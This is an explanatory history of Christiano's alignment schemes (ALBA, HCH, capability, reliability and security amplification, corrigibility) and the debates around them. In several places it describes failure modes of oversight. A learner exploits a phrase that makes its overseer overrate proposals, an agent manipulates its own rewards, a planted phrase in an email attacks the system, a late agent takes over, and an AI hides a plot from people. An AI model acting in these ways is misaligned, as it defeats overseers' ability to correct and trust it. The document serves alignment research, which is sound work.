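Training a whole series of agents takes longer than training only the last one, though perhaps not much longer. Christiano calculated that if each agent took only 20 per cent as long to train as its successor, all the earlier agents together would add 25 per cent (0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + ...) to the training time of the last.

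He also described a version with one agent, which learns continuously and helps to set its own rewards. This is close to what he had proposed in 2014, and he expected it to be more practical than separate rounds. But the agent could learn to manipulate the rewards, which could then encourage more manipulation. Limiting the learner's ability is also harder without separate rounds. Christiano kept the explicit sequence of rounds mainly because it was easier to analyse.

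### The induction argument

Christiano argued that ALBA's agents would be safe by induction, meaning that the safety of each agent would follow from the safety of the one before. He called the property that has to carry over being "aligned at capacity c". Roughly, an agent has this property if it does its best to do what people want and has competence c. Two lemmas, or intermediate claims, connect the agents:

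- Oversight lemma: if Bⁿ⁻¹ is aligned and its capacity is above cⁿ, then the Aⁿ that it trains is aligned at capacity cⁿ.
- Bootstrapping lemma: if Aⁿ is aligned at capacity cⁿ, then Bⁿ is aligned at a capacity above cⁿ⁺¹.

The argument starts with the human, B⁰, whose capacity is above c¹. By the oversight lemma A¹ is aligned, by the bootstrapping lemma so is B¹, by the oversight lemma so is A², and so on. The constants have to satisfy

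cⁿ < cⁿ⁺¹ < capacity of Bⁿ

If the first inequality fails, the new learner is no better than the old one. If the second fails, the learner may be able to outwit its overseer.

The step Christiano called weakest is in the oversight lemma. Even an overseer more capable than the learner may fail to think of something the learner thinks of. Reinforcement learning makes this more likely because it tries many actions and keeps those that score well. Suppose A² finds a phrase that makes B¹ overrate any proposal containing it. B¹ might be better than A² at every conference task and still never have considered that phrase. Training would then teach A² to use it, and the error would pass into B² and A³.

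The constants also treat capacity as a single quantity, which Christiano's later description casts doubt on. In March 2017 he wrote that he thought of capabilities as only partly ordered, so neither of two typical agents is better at everything. He expected a trained agent to have roughly those of its overseer's abilities that its learning algorithm could acquire. If that is right, an overseer can be far ahead of its learner overall but behind it at a particular skill, including one that helps with deception. Limiting the learner's overall performance would not necessarily prevent this.

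In an online discussion of ALBA, a sceptic raised another worry, that A¹, the first machine in the chain, is less capable than a human but has to help train its successor. The sceptic doubted that even one human in a hundred could do that job without being misled by bad philosophical arguments. Christiano expected that about as many people could use a working scheme as can learn to write a compiler, a program that translates code for a machine to run. He also thought that an employee who thought a hundred times faster than he did but was bad at philosophy would still know to refer philosophical questions to him. The sceptic asked how such an employee would recognise a philosophical question, especially one that nobody had yet identified. That seems a fair objection to the bootstrapping lemma too, because an agent that misses a question in one step may miss it in all thousand steps.

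Neither lemma had a proof. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda*, a broadly sympathetic critique, argues that ALBA depends on several plausible claims, such as that amplification works and that an overseer can understand what its learner is doing. When researchers find such a claim plausible but have no model that makes it probable, it is hard for them to know what to work on next. The critique also argues that ALBA can match only systems whose power comes from learning. A system can learn to recognise objects because somebody can tell it when it is right, but people reach philosophical conclusions by reasoning that no feedback fully explains.

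Christiano mostly accepted this account of his position. He replied that learning was already the main component of powerful AI and posed much harder safety problems than the alternatives. He didn't expect a formal proof, but hoped for an argument based on plausible empirical assumptions backed by very good evidence. In March 2017 he gave the basic strategy a chance of "perhaps as high as 50%" of eventually working for state-of-the-art agents of this kind.

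### Whether "aligned at capacity c" makes sense

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong thought ALBA good in practice, but in *ALBA: can you be "aligned" at increased "capacity"?* (2017) he doubted that "aligned" had any meaning separate from capacity. If it has none, there is no separate property for the induction to preserve from one agent to the next.

His example starts with a reward function r that matches human happiness perfectly in ordinary circumstances and in a few unusual ones that people have thought of. A human, B⁰, trains A¹ with a reward r¹, B¹ trains A² with r², and so on. If the humans never look for stranger test cases, these rewards can at best get closer and closer to r. Eventually some agent Aⁿ is powerful enough to take over. Bⁿ⁻¹ doesn't object, since it has the same objective. Aⁿ then pushes the world into circumstances where r no longer matches human happiness,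 and it keeps maximising r, probably with disastrous results.

No agent's goal changes in this story. Armstrong said that things went wrong at Aⁿ in one sense, at A¹ in another, and at the human in a third. The agents all have the same flaw, but only the last is strong enough for it to matter.

Christiano agreed that his abstractions were a likely place for the whole approach to fail, but said that Armstrong had misread "aligned at capacity c". The phrase was supposed to mean that an agent tries, with competence c, to do what people want on every input, not that it behaves well on everyday inputs. On this reading, Armstrong's early agents were never aligned, because an agent that chooses r for its successor, when people can see that maximising r would make them lose control, is not trying to do what they want. Christiano added that one can try to help someone without knowing what they really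 want, and that this would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

A reader of the LessWrong copy of Armstrong's post pointed out the same ambiguity. An agent aligned with people's underlying values stays aligned as its capacity grows, but if it is aligned only in the cases its designers foresaw, more capacity may lead it into cases they didn't foresee. *AI alignment topics*, Christiano's undated call for research proposals, probably added to the confusion by defining AI alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". A well-meaning but incompetent system would not do that, so under this definition alignment depends on capacity.

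Another commenter replied that the agents in Armstrong's story have foresight that ALBA would not give them. Each learner maximises only its next score, so it can plan only as well as its overseer's scores allow. If the overseers understand only ordinary circumstances, Aⁿ should be clumsy in extraordinary ones and unable to run the world there. This seems right if training works as intended, but it is less reassuring if a learner can learn a general ability to plan and use it for something other than its score.

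The exchange ended with a narrower disagreement. Christiano gave the example of a program trained on labelled examples, which is basically trying to do what he wants but may "generalize catastrophically" to situations it has not seen. Armstrong said that this probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano answered that this failure could happen even with a perfect reward function, so it was a general problem of reliable machine learning that researchers could treat separately from ALBA. Armstrong disagreed, arguing that if the reward function had no problem, ALBA was unnecessarily complicated.

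Christiano's definition gives "aligned" a meaning separate from capacity, but it makes alignment very hard to check. An overseer can observe an agent on only some inputs, while the induction holds only if the agent tries to help on all of them. Christiano said during the exchange that "benign" was probably a more useful concept, though still an extremely informal one.

Armstrong returned to the subject in 2018, after Christiano had confirmed to him that an aligned agent must also judge stronger agents in a way that makes them aligned and leads them to pass the property on to the agents they judge. Armstrong granted that this property could pass from agent to agent, but found it much less intuitive. He expected that for most concepts of alignment, the induction would either fail or be unnecessary because the concept already contained everything people value.

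### The first use of "amplification" and "distillation" together

Christiano already called the two steps "amplification" and "distillation" in the ALBA essay, two years before Cotra's summary of IDA. Amplification produces Bⁿ from Aⁿ, and distillation produces Aⁿ from Bⁿ⁻¹.

In 2016 Christiano also called amplification "algorithm learning" and distillation "approval-maximization", the terms that make up the acronym, and he used "bootstrapping" as another name for amplification. "Approval-maximization" describes distillation well, since the learner seeks its overseer's approval. "Algorithm learning" fits amplification less obviously, but an agent that runs for many steps with a memory is in effect carrying out an algorithm, and ALBA learns what to do at each step.

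The meaning of "bootstrapping" had narrowed since *Approval-directed bootstrapping*, the follow-up of December 2014, where it meant the whole process by which weaker agents oversee stronger ones. In ALBA it could mean just the step that makes an agent stronger. In his October 2016 essay on capability amplification, Christiano noted that he had earlier called this step "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification". He dropped both terms as too broad, since a policy can be amplified in other ways and "bootstrapping" is "used all over the place".

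Christiano soon used "bootstrapping" for the whole loop again. *Scalable AI control* (Christiano, 2017), a set of slides from January of that year, presents the scheme under the heading "Bootstrapping reward functions for RL" (reinforcement learning). An expert trains a weak agent, the expert and the agent think together for longer to find better decisions, and the process repeats. The slides point to code for ALBA but use neither "amplification" nor "distillation", which Christiano had first paired eleven months earlier.

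This history relies on the Medium text, which Christiano could have revised after February 2016. The Arbital copies provide a check for several older essays, but Christiano's index of them doesn't include ALBA. The October 2016 note supports an early date for "amplification", at least as part of a longer phrase, but not for "distillation".

"Distillation" was also a loose borrowing. In machine learning, knowledge distillation compresses a large neural network by training a small one to reproduce its output probabilities, such as 0.7 for one reply and 0.2 for another. In ALBA, the learner proposes a reply and the overseer scores it, say at 0.9. The overseer never has to write a reply itself, so the learner can arrive at one that the overseer would not have produced, or at one that exploits a flaw in the scoring. A network trained to copy a larger network's outputs has much less opportunity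 to do either. In both techniques, a process that uses more resources trains one that uses fewer, and ALBA mainly saves thinking time.

The meaning of "approval" also changed. In the 2014 essay, the agent Arthur acts on a prediction of what Hugh would think after long reflection, and Hugh is a person even when he has machines to help him. In ALBA, A² acts on the approval of B¹, which is A¹ with more time and a memory. The human's judgment reaches A² only through what A¹ learned from it, and A¹⁰ only through nine earlier learners.

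### ALBA as a program

Christiano also wrote ALBA as code, in the *alba* repository on GitHub, to be precise about how the system would work. The code used stand-ins for the necessary AI capabilities, so it could not train a powerful agent. In his notes on the code, he warned that it had "deal-breaking problems" and would definitely not be aligned if someone ran it with powerful AI. The function he sketched on his January 2017 slide is named `hopefully_aligned_agent`.

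In the code an agent is anything that takes an observation and returns an action together with a new agent, which is its own updated state. Most of the other functions turn one agent into another. Several of Christiano's terms became functions of this kind:

| Function | What it returns |
|---|---|
| `HCH(A)` | an agent that can divide a question among further copies of A |
| `amplify(A)` | a slower, more powerful version of A |
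| `ALBA(H, n)` | an agent that is supposed to be aligned with H but much smarter |

Writing the terms as functions meant deciding what each one applied to. Christiano had introduced HCH a month before ALBA as an idealised arrangement of humans who consult one another. In the repository, `HCH` accepts any agent, human or machine, and `amplify` uses it as a component, which made the idealised process part of a practical step.

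In the code, the placeholder for the distillation step is called `TransparentHybrid`; the notes list no function called "distil". The placeholder would need to be replaced with a real algorithm that combines imitation and reinforcement learning. Distillation in the code is therefore broader than in the essay, where the learner is trained only on scores.

One version, `memoizer_ALBA`, does run. It replaces the learning algorithm with a program that memorises answers and asks whenever it meets a new situation. At first it has no answers, so it asks the person at the keyboard, who can reply or type `ask` to send a smaller question to a new agent. That agent has no answers either, so the smaller question comes back to the same person. The program stores each answer for the next time the identical situation occurs. Christiano wished users "good luck getting it to do anything", since the program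 cannot generalise from stored answers.

ALBA also differs from later versions in what `amplify` takes as its argument. In ALBA the function takes one agent, A, just as Bⁿ in the February 2016 essay is Aⁿ with more time and a memory. On the January 2017 slides, the human expert works alongside the agent when it is strengthened. Armstrong's March 2018 critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, gives the loop as Distil(Amplify(H, A[n])), where H is the human. "Amplification" had come to include a person in every round, whereas in the original ALBA the person could leave after the first.

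## Capability amplification and its companion terms, 2016–2017

In the ALBA essay, amplification was a single line of an algorithm, which said to run the agent for many steps and give it a memory. In October 2016 Christiano published separate essays on three problems involved in that step. The first, capability amplification, is how to combine copies of a weak agent into a stronger one. The second, reliability amplification, is how to make the combined copies fail less often by chance, and the third, security amplification, is how to make them harder to trick.

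### A stronger system from a weak agent

Christiano stated the problem of capability amplification most clearly in March 2017. The task is to use a weak agent A and a human expert H to produce a much more capable system, which he wrote as Hᴬ. The new system may take far longer than A to make each decision, but it has to stay benign, so it must not pick up new preferences as it becomes more capable.

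Christiano's example gives H an hour to deliberate and lets H consult A thousands of times. Whatever H decides at the end is the output of Hᴬ. If ten speakers have cancelled, the conference chair could ask A a few thousand small questions, such as which rooms are free at ten o'clock or whether two talks cover the same ground, and then write a new timetable. A might answer every question correctly and still be unable to write the timetable itself. Hᴬ takes thousands of times as many resources to run as A, which he accepted because a later training step would turn it into an agent that needs far fewer.

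The original October essay, *capability amplification*, gives a smaller example. A person has 20 seconds to say whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A doesn't know, but it does know how to measure solubility and that a litre of water dissolves 360 grams of salt or 2 kilograms of sugar. The person combines these answers and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble.

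The problem changed slightly between the two essays. In October Christiano asked only for a "better" policy, meaning one that people would be at least as happy with in any situation likely to arise. That single ranking covers both skill and good intentions, which he treated separately in March. He also used A⁺ differently. In October it stood for the slow, amplified system, which may need a day to respond, but by March it stood for the next fast agent, trained with the amplified system as overseer.

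Christiano gave two reasons why the problem might be easier than building a good AI system from scratch. The builders start with a policy A that is only slightly weaker than the one they want, and they may spend a day on what A does in a second. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who commented on the 2019 reprint, thought a weak starting policy was no help. If people could efficiently turn any weak policy into a stronger one, they could start with a neural network with random weights and repeat the step until they had solved the whole problem. Shah was more hopeful about the extra time and about starting from a policy as good as a person's.

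To measure progress, Christiano defined reachability over the set of policies that some technology can run efficiently, such as those that a ten-layer neural network can represent. Policy C is reachable from policy A if a chain of policies in this set leads from A to C and none is better than the amplification of the one before it. An obstruction divides the set into a lower and an upper part, such that amplifying a lower policy never produces one as good as any upper policy.

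Christiano constructed a simple obstruction to capability amplification. Suppose a person's brain contains a random function f that assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits, and the only way to learn a string's value is to read it to that person, one bit per second. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, nobody can find the value for a string of N + 1 bits, and repeating the procedure doesn't help. Christiano would not have minded losing arbitrary bits, and he thought it tolerable to lose subtle facts about human values, since an agent without them could still avoid obvious disasters and stay under control while it learned more. But if f contained knowledge of how to make accurate predictions, competitors who had that knowledge might win.

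Another commenter, Chris Leong, doubted that reachability was a very useful concept. A chain may pass through any policy that is no better than the last amplification, and a worse policy may give a better result when amplified next, so someone has to know which worse policy to choose. Christiano's March 2017 argument avoids this difficulty by assuming that if A is at least as capable as B, then Hᴬ is at least as capable as Hᴮ.

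### Weak and strong HCH

Repeated amplification produces a series of policies that starts with ∅, which does nothing. Its amplification, ∅⁺, is a person working alone. ∅⁺⁺ is a person who can consult ∅⁺, and ∅⁺⁺⁺ is a person who can consult ∅⁺⁺. Under fairly simple assumptions, the series approaches a fixed policy, Ω, which Christiano described as very similar to HCH. If Ω can't do something, repeated amplification won't produce a system that can.

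HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH", a recursive acronym that Yudkowsky suggested. In *Humans Consulting HCH*, Hugh has a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano knew of no better way to precisely specify "a human's enlightened judgment".

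Multiplication is an easy case. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a review by Ought, a research organisation that studied how to divide up thinking tasks, describes a worker who has to calculate 351 × 5019. The worker could ask one copy for 300 × 5019 and another for 51 × 5019. Adding their answers, 1,505,700 and 255,969, gives 1,761,669. The copies can split their own questions in the same way.

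This works only if the questions get simpler. If Hugh passes every question on unchanged, the copies form an endless chain in which nobody does any work. The definition may also have several solutions. In the comments on the reprint, a reader imagined an answer that brainwashes whoever receives it into giving the same answer. A tree in which everybody gives that answer fits the definition. Christiano agreed that HCH is not unique if the chains of questions never end, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work.

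In this original version, now known as weak HCH, a copy answers one question and disappears. In strong HCH, a person can return to a copy consulted earlier, which remembers the conversation, and can send other copies a pointer to it. A pointer refers to something without displaying it, as a page number refers to a page. Pointers help with tasks that are too large for one person to read. In Ought's example, no worker could read a list of a million items in a 15-minute shift, but a worker can pass on a pointer to the list and ask others to examine small parts of it. Christiano later used plain "HCH" for the strong form, which confused some readers.

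Weak and strong HCH are ideal limits that nobody can run, because they require unlimited copies of one person, each of whom waits, without forgetting anything, while the copies below finish their work. Christiano therefore defined variants that a machine could run. If P is a prediction algorithm, HCHᴾ is P's prediction of what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ. This differs from P's prediction of HCH because the person in HCHᴾ consults the imperfect predictor instead of an ideal copy. Christiano expected HCHᴾ to make worse predictions but to be easier to build. He also defined max-HCH, in which a reinforcement learner seeks a high evaluation from a person who has consulted the same learner. Intuitively, he thought that max-HCH could probably be as capable as its underlying learner, but that HCHᴾ probably could not match its predictor.

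Even the ideal's capabilities are hard to estimate. A commenter asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. Christiano guessed that the tree could get roughly from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, at least with pointers. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. The commenter was doubtful, because one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. Christiano had chosen a similar task as a hard case in October 2016. If no copy has time to understand relativity, the understanding has to be spread over many copies, who must still somehow write correct sentences for a textbook. His later guess was an intuition that this can work, with no experiment to support it.

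### How errors multiply

A large tree also has many chances to go wrong. Suppose A fails on one input in a million and Hᴬ calls it 1,000 times. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that a new fast agent learns from Hᴬ and inherits this failure rate. If H calls the new agent 1,000 times, the probability becomes

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The calculation assumes that the calls fail independently, that one bad answer ruins the result, that H neither makes nor catches mistakes, and that training leaves the failure rate unchanged. A chair who checks A's answers would do better. If failures tend to occur together, the first figure could also be well below 0.1 per cent, but not higher.

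Reliability amplification addresses this growth. It aims to turn a policy that usually works into one that works much more reliably. Christiano assumed that each copy of the agent is bad with probability ε, and that bad copies act as adversaries. He proposed letting three copies talk and having each suggest an action. Each copy then votes for every suggestion it approves of, and the system picks at random among the suggestions with the most votes.

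With ε at 0.1 per cent, two or more of the three copies are bad about three times in a million, and the vote fails. Exactly one copy is bad about 0.3 per cent of the time. If the two good copies can't recognise its suggestion, a random pick selects it a third of the time, and the failure rate stays at 0.1 per cent. If they can recognise it more often than chance, the rate falls. If they always recognise it, the rate is about three in a million.

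Even in this best case, the vote doesn't quite bring the failure rate in the example back down to A's original one in a million. The 1,000 calls multiply ε by 1,000, and the vote turns the result into three times its square. The final failure rate is 3,000,000ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below about one in three million. An agent that starts above this threshold needs further rounds of voting. Christiano made the general point that squaring a small enough error more than makes up for multiplying it by a constant.

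Christiano expected real agents to do less well and perhaps to reduce errors only by a constant factor. Voting also reduces capability somewhat, because the copies spend time arguing instead of working on the problem. Suppose capability amplification multiplies failures by 1,000 and each round of voting divides them by 10. Three rounds of voting cancel the added failures from one amplification, so the system makes progress only if the amplification adds more capability than the three rounds remove. Christiano thought it quite plausible that some procedure would meet a condition of this kind, but he was not sure.

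Engineers already protect computers from faults by having three of them vote, but this relies on correct computers all giving the same answer, which good agents may not do. If there are 99 good actions and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on any of them, the failure rate can never fall below 1 per cent. Plans that take several steps are harder still, because three good copies may have three different plans, and the first vote then commits the group to a plan that only one of them understands. A bad copy that is much cleverer than the others could also dominate the discussion.

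A project's need for reliability amplification depends on how it does distillation. An agent that imitates its overseer also imitates the overseer's occasional failures. An approval-directed agent with a reward between 0 and 1 has some protection. An overseer that fails 1 per cent of the time changes the expected reward of any action by at most 0.01, so the agent should still avoid actions that the overseer normally rates very badly. Christiano nevertheless added the voting scheme to his ALBA code.

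### Attacks and meta-execution

Voting does not help against an input that defeats all the copies. In *Universality and security amplification*, a later post, Christiano imagined a group of copies of himself. If one copy felt "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn", as he might on one day in a million, the others could contain the damage. But a clever argument that persuaded one copy to sabotage the group would persuade every copy that heard it. He called such an input an attack. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a system that is harder to attack than any one of them. Christiano measured security by how hard the bad inputs are to find, because an input that nobody can find does no harm in practice.

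By late October 2016 his main proposal for both capability and security amplification was meta-execution. Unlike HCH, it is a procedure that people or machines can carry out. Copies of the agent A build up a decision by answering questions about what should happen next, rather than A making the decision directly. They work on a tree of messages that contain text and pointers, and each copy sees only a few messages at a time. A copy can look at another part of the tree, create a new copy, send a message or reply. The first copy has a limited budget, for example 10⁹ operations, and must give part of it to any copy it consults, so the process has to end.

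Meta-execution adds a level to HCH. In HCH, a person who receives a question decides what to do with it, whereas in meta-execution a tree of copies works out what that person should do. Ought describes this as replacing the human worker with another system made of human workers.

The extra level might make attacks harder. Suppose a speaker's email to the conference system contains a phrase that makes A behave badly (Christiano's made-up example was "not playing solitaire"). No copy has to read the whole email. One copy sees only that it contains a sentence with a certain list of words, and another sees a single word. The attacker now has to get the copies to write the phrase themselves, which the copies can make difficult by varying their wording at random. Christiano later added a note that meta-execution alone cannot achieve security amplification, though he still found the basic approach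 plausible.

The later post tries to make the idea measurable. Let μ(Q) be the probability that a person who picks questions at random, in any of several sensible ways, picks question Q. The complexity of Q, in bits, is then

k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)

Christiano hoped that copies could keep splitting complex questions into simpler ones until they reached a basic level of complexity, k⁰. If the simplest attack on a person has complexity kᴬ, which is above k⁰, the copies can split every dangerous question into parts too simple to contain an attack. He estimated that when a question is split into 16 parts, each part must omit about 5 bits of information about the whole. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions would contain no attack on a careful, well-briefed person, but unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. Ten people each testing a question every 30 seconds could check about 2 million a year.

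The system loses some abilities under this protection. If nobody is allowed to look at a whole French sentence, the translation will be worse. Christiano wrote that after enough rounds, the system might know no French and only be able to recommend a dictionary. He did not know whether enough copies of such a restricted overseer could still become arbitrarily capable at other tasks, a question he discussed under the name "universality".

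### ALBA as one implementation

On 19 March 2017 Christiano combined these problems in "Benign model-free RL". In model-free reinforcement learning, an agent learns directly from rewards how to act, without learning a model of the world to plan with. Christiano noted that the essay overlapped a great deal with the one on ALBA, but he hoped it would be clearer. He now treated ALBA as only one implementation of a general strategy, which he considered much more important. Other researchers could now replace details such as ALBA's external memory and its limits on each learner's capability.

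The strategy has three ingredients:

- Reward learning uses the judgments of a benign overseer to construct a reward function that can train a weaker benign agent.
- Robustness keeps the trained agent benign on inputs unlike those in its training, although it may be incompetent there.
- Amplification combines the agent with a person to make a stronger overseer.

Reward learning and robustness alone would produce weaker and weaker agents, so amplification has to reverse the decline. The sequence runs:

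1. H, the human expert, oversees the training of A, which is less capable than H but much faster.
2. H and many copies of A together form Hᴬ, which is more capable than A and costs about as much to run as H.
3. Hᴬ oversees the training of A⁺, which is as fast as A but more capable.
4. H and many copies of A⁺ form Hᴬ⁺, which oversees the next agent.

In the notation of the ALBA essay, A corresponds to A¹ and A⁺ to A², but Hᴬ, unlike B¹, includes a person.

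Christiano made two claims about the sequence but had not formalised either. The first was that every agent in it is benign, by the same kind of induction as in ALBA. He warned that the probability of failure might grow exponentially along the chain, in which case the amplification step would have to satisfy a stricter condition. The second was that the last agent would perform as well as any that the same learning algorithms could produce. Suppose the agents stopped improving below that level. If, for every level below the maximum, amplification can carry some agent past it, then amplifying an agent close enough to the level where they stopped would yield an overseer above it, and training would preserve the gain. This argument assumes that amplification meets no obstruction, which the October essay had left open.

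*Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 critique, objects that no single concrete setup seems to make the whole scheme work at once. It adds that Christiano's answers to some objections seem to make other difficulties worse. The separate names give this objection some force. Capability amplification increases errors, reliability amplification uses up capability, and security amplification gives up skills like translation, so solving each problem separately may not solve them all together. In the contents of his 2018 sequence, Christiano lists capability amplification among the open questions, and reliability amplification, security amplification and meta-execution among "possible approaches".

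The strategy's overhead also depends on how often the overseer must judge the agent's actions. Christiano hoped for an overhead of 20 per cent (10% + 0.01% × 1,000), which assumes that the overseer uses 1,000 times the agent's resources and judges only one action in 10,000. If it had to judge one in 100, the overhead would be 10% + 1% × 1,000 = 1,010%, and training would take about eleven times the resources needed without the scheme. If the overseer used a million times the agent's resources, it could judge only one action in ten million to keep the overhead at 20 per cent. In the longer term, Christiano aimed for an overhead that would shrink towards zero as the learning algorithms improved.

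Christiano pointed out that a single, continuously learning agent still forms a kind of chain, because the agent at each moment oversees its successor at the next and passes on everything it has learned. To keep the agent from manipulating its own rewards, H could sometimes judge without its help, or consult an older version of it, as programmers sometimes do to stabilise game-playing systems that train against themselves. Both remedies partly bring back the separate rounds that the single agent was supposed to replace.

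## From "control" and "benign" to "aligned" and "corrigible", 2016–2018

In ALBA and in the more general strategy of March 2017, the agents were supposed to be safe because each would pass a safety property on to the next. Christiano's word for that property also changed, but at different times from the names of the training scheme. He called it "aligned" in February 2016 and soon afterwards "benign". In June 2017 he decided he should have been arguing for "corrigible", and in April 2018 he returned to "aligned" and defined it.

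### "Control" as the name of the problem

Christiano took the phrase "AI control" from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom distinguishes two versions of the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates work to an agent whose aims may differ from their own. One is between people, such as the conference chair and the contractors who build her system. The other, which Christiano meant by "control", is between people and the machine.

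In an essay posted on Arbital, Christiano recommended aiming for "scalable" AI control, meaning methods that keep working, and preferably work better, as AI systems become more capable. He thought people would accept this phrase more readily than "the superintelligence control problem" or "omni-safety".

In *AI "safety" vs "control" vs "alignment"* (19 November 2016), he arranged the three terms from broad to narrow. AI safety covered the risks from AI in general. AI control was about getting systems to try to do the right thing and keeping them from pursuing the wrong one. Value alignment, the narrowest, was about building systems that share human preferences, including working out what those preferences are. By these definitions, the conference system could be under control without being value-aligned, because it might know almost nothing about what the chair cares about in life and still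 ask before spending her money.

Researchers now mostly use "AI control" to mean restraining a system that may already be working against people, for example by monitoring it or building in an off-switch. Bostrom's term covered such measures, but Christiano's essays were mostly about building systems that would not need them. A search for "AI control" in the current literature will therefore mainly find work on a different subject from Christiano's.

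### "Benign" and the argument by induction

The meaning of "benign" is easiest to infer from Christiano's "Benign model-free RL" (March 2017), where a benign system is one without unwanted preferences, even if it is incompetent. The opposite was "malign". Christiano told Wei Dai, a computer engineer and one of his most persistent critics, that this just meant "actively optimizing for something bad".

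A benign system can therefore be useless or even dangerous. Dai asked about an AI that lets hostile messages from other AIs reach its user, who then comes to false philosophical conclusions. Dai thought such a system clearly wasn't benign. Christiano thought it was, and compared it to a window, which is benign but doesn't keep out sights that would drive a person mad. He added that a benign system might still blow up the world through incompetence.

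This property is weak enough to suit an argument by induction, which needs a single property that every agent in the chain can have, even though the agents differ enormously in ability. Even a simple agent can be free of unwanted aims. It could not represent all of the chair's values, so "shares all of the chair's values" would not work as the property. "Makes good decisions about conferences" would fail at the first step, because the first trained agent, A, makes worse decisions than the human expert, H. If every copy of A is free of unwanted aims, the argument only has to show that combining the copies with H into Hᴬ doesn't create any, and that training the next agent, A⁺, doesn't either.

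Neither step is automatic. A committee can pursue something that none of its members wants, and Christiano called preventing this the key challenge of amplification. The absence of other aims is also hard to verify, because the conference system could reply politely to every speaker and still have one. And the property may be a matter of degree. If each round of training slightly distorts the preferences that an agent learns, the tenth agent may want something quite different from what H wants.

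### Corrigibility as a replacement for benignity

Christiano addressed such gradual distortions in his essay *Corrigibility* (10 June 2017). He credited the concept to Yudkowsky and the word to Robert Miles. He used the word "in the broadest possible sense", though earlier discussions had often focused on narrow behaviours such as respecting an off-switch. A corrigible agent in his sense helps people find out whether they built the right AI and correct their mistakes. It also keeps them informed, helps them make better decisions, leaves them in control of their resources, and works to ensure that later systems do the same.

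He argued first that a benign act-based agent will be corrigible if its overseer wants it to be. Such an agent follows the overseer's short-term preferences, which include wanting it to turn off when somebody presses the off button, so it doesn't need a carefully balanced incentive to do so.

Christiano did not think that the agent would need a very accurate model of people for this. If it is considering a plan because the plan would deceive the overseer, it should easily predict that the overseer will object. Yudkowsky had suggested that this idea of what is easy to predict was very anthropocentric. Christiano disagreed because he thought recognising a deception is objectively simpler than devising one. He was much more worried about agents that accept correction only because it serves long-term values they share with the overseer, since even a slight difference in those values would make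 the two adversaries.

He also claimed that corrigible agents tend to become more corrigible over time. An agent normally prefers successors that share its preferences, so a distortion in those preferences will persist or grow. A corrigible agent prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows the overseer would like the approximation to improve. Suppose A has wrongly learned that the conference chair likes early starts. If A is corrigible, it will also help her find out why every session begins at seven, and her correction will carry over to A⁺. Christiano compared a series of such agents to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of on a balance beam. He had used the image of a crater to make a similar claim about act-based agents.

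He then revised his earlier arguments about amplification, reliability and security, writing that in all of them "I should actually have been arguing for corrigibility rather than benignity". Small drifts in an agent's values would no longer matter unless they destroyed its corrigibility, and a good enough formal definition might work in place of an exact one.

Corrigibility requires more of a weak agent than benignity does. A window, for example, is benign but not corrigible, because it does nothing to correct mistakes, its own or anyone else's. A corrigible agent has to recognise that it may be wrong about its overseer and act accordingly.

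Christiano also acknowledged that some small changes to an agent would still throw it out of the ravine, and that learned corrigibility can't protect an agent when the learning itself fails on unfamiliar inputs. He gave about a 50 per cent chance that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that will matter in analysing AI systems. Yudkowsky wanted a principle simple enough for people to formalise and check before anyone relied on it, because otherwise a system that seemed corrigible while it was less intelligent than people might behave in unforeseen ways when it reconsidered the principle once it was more intelligent. Christiano replied that the agent would not consider the principle explicitly, and that human supervision of its reasoning steps would instead have shaped how it reasons.

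A reader of the 2018 reprint pointed out a drawback of corrigibility. If people can always override the commitments their AI makes, no other AI can trust those commitments more than it trusts the people. An AI that enforces a treaty could not be corrigible by either party to it. One response in the comments treated binding agreements as a separate problem from delegation.

### The switch to "alignment" and the definition of April 2018

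In 2017 Christiano began to write "alignment" instead of "control". He probably switched between March, when he wrote of "AI control", and the June essay, where he wrote of "alignment". Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, had suggested the change in an email thread with about a dozen people who often used the term "AI alignment". Bensinger proposed the term as a synonym for Bostrom's control problem, and later explained that he had meant only the problem between people and machines. Christiano had no strong feelings about terminology and went along with the others.

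The switch moved "alignment" from the narrowest of the three problems in Christiano's November 2016 scheme to the middle one. The adjective "aligned" had never quite fitted that scheme, since the ALBA essay had already used "aligned at capacity c" to describe an agent that does its best to do what people want. Christiano later noted that "aligned" and "the alignment problem" could have separate definitions, and that this had caused part of the confusion between him and Dai.

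Christiano published his definition on 7 April 2018, after a long exchange with Dai about what he meant. He called an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, if "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". His example was a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to help. The assistant may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one, and still be aligned. More knowledge would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned.

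In Christiano's example, A thinks that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is "trying to do what H wants" depends on how one reads the phrase. On what philosophers call the *de re* reading, "what H wants" refers to oranges, which A is not trying to buy. On the *de dicto* reading, A is trying to do whatever H wants, and buying apples is a mistaken attempt at it. Christiano intended the *de dicto* reading, so he counted A as aligned.

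Under the same reading, an AI could make much worse mistakes and still count as aligned. Dai asked about an AI that, having failed to learn that its user would object, simulates minds in enough detail for them to suffer. Christiano classed this as a moral error by a system that was still trying to do what its user wanted. By contrast, an AI that secretly plots to kill everyone is not aligned, since it hides the plot because it knows that people don't want it. He accepted that an aligned AI might technically kill everyone by mistake, and thought that any sensible definition would allow for this.

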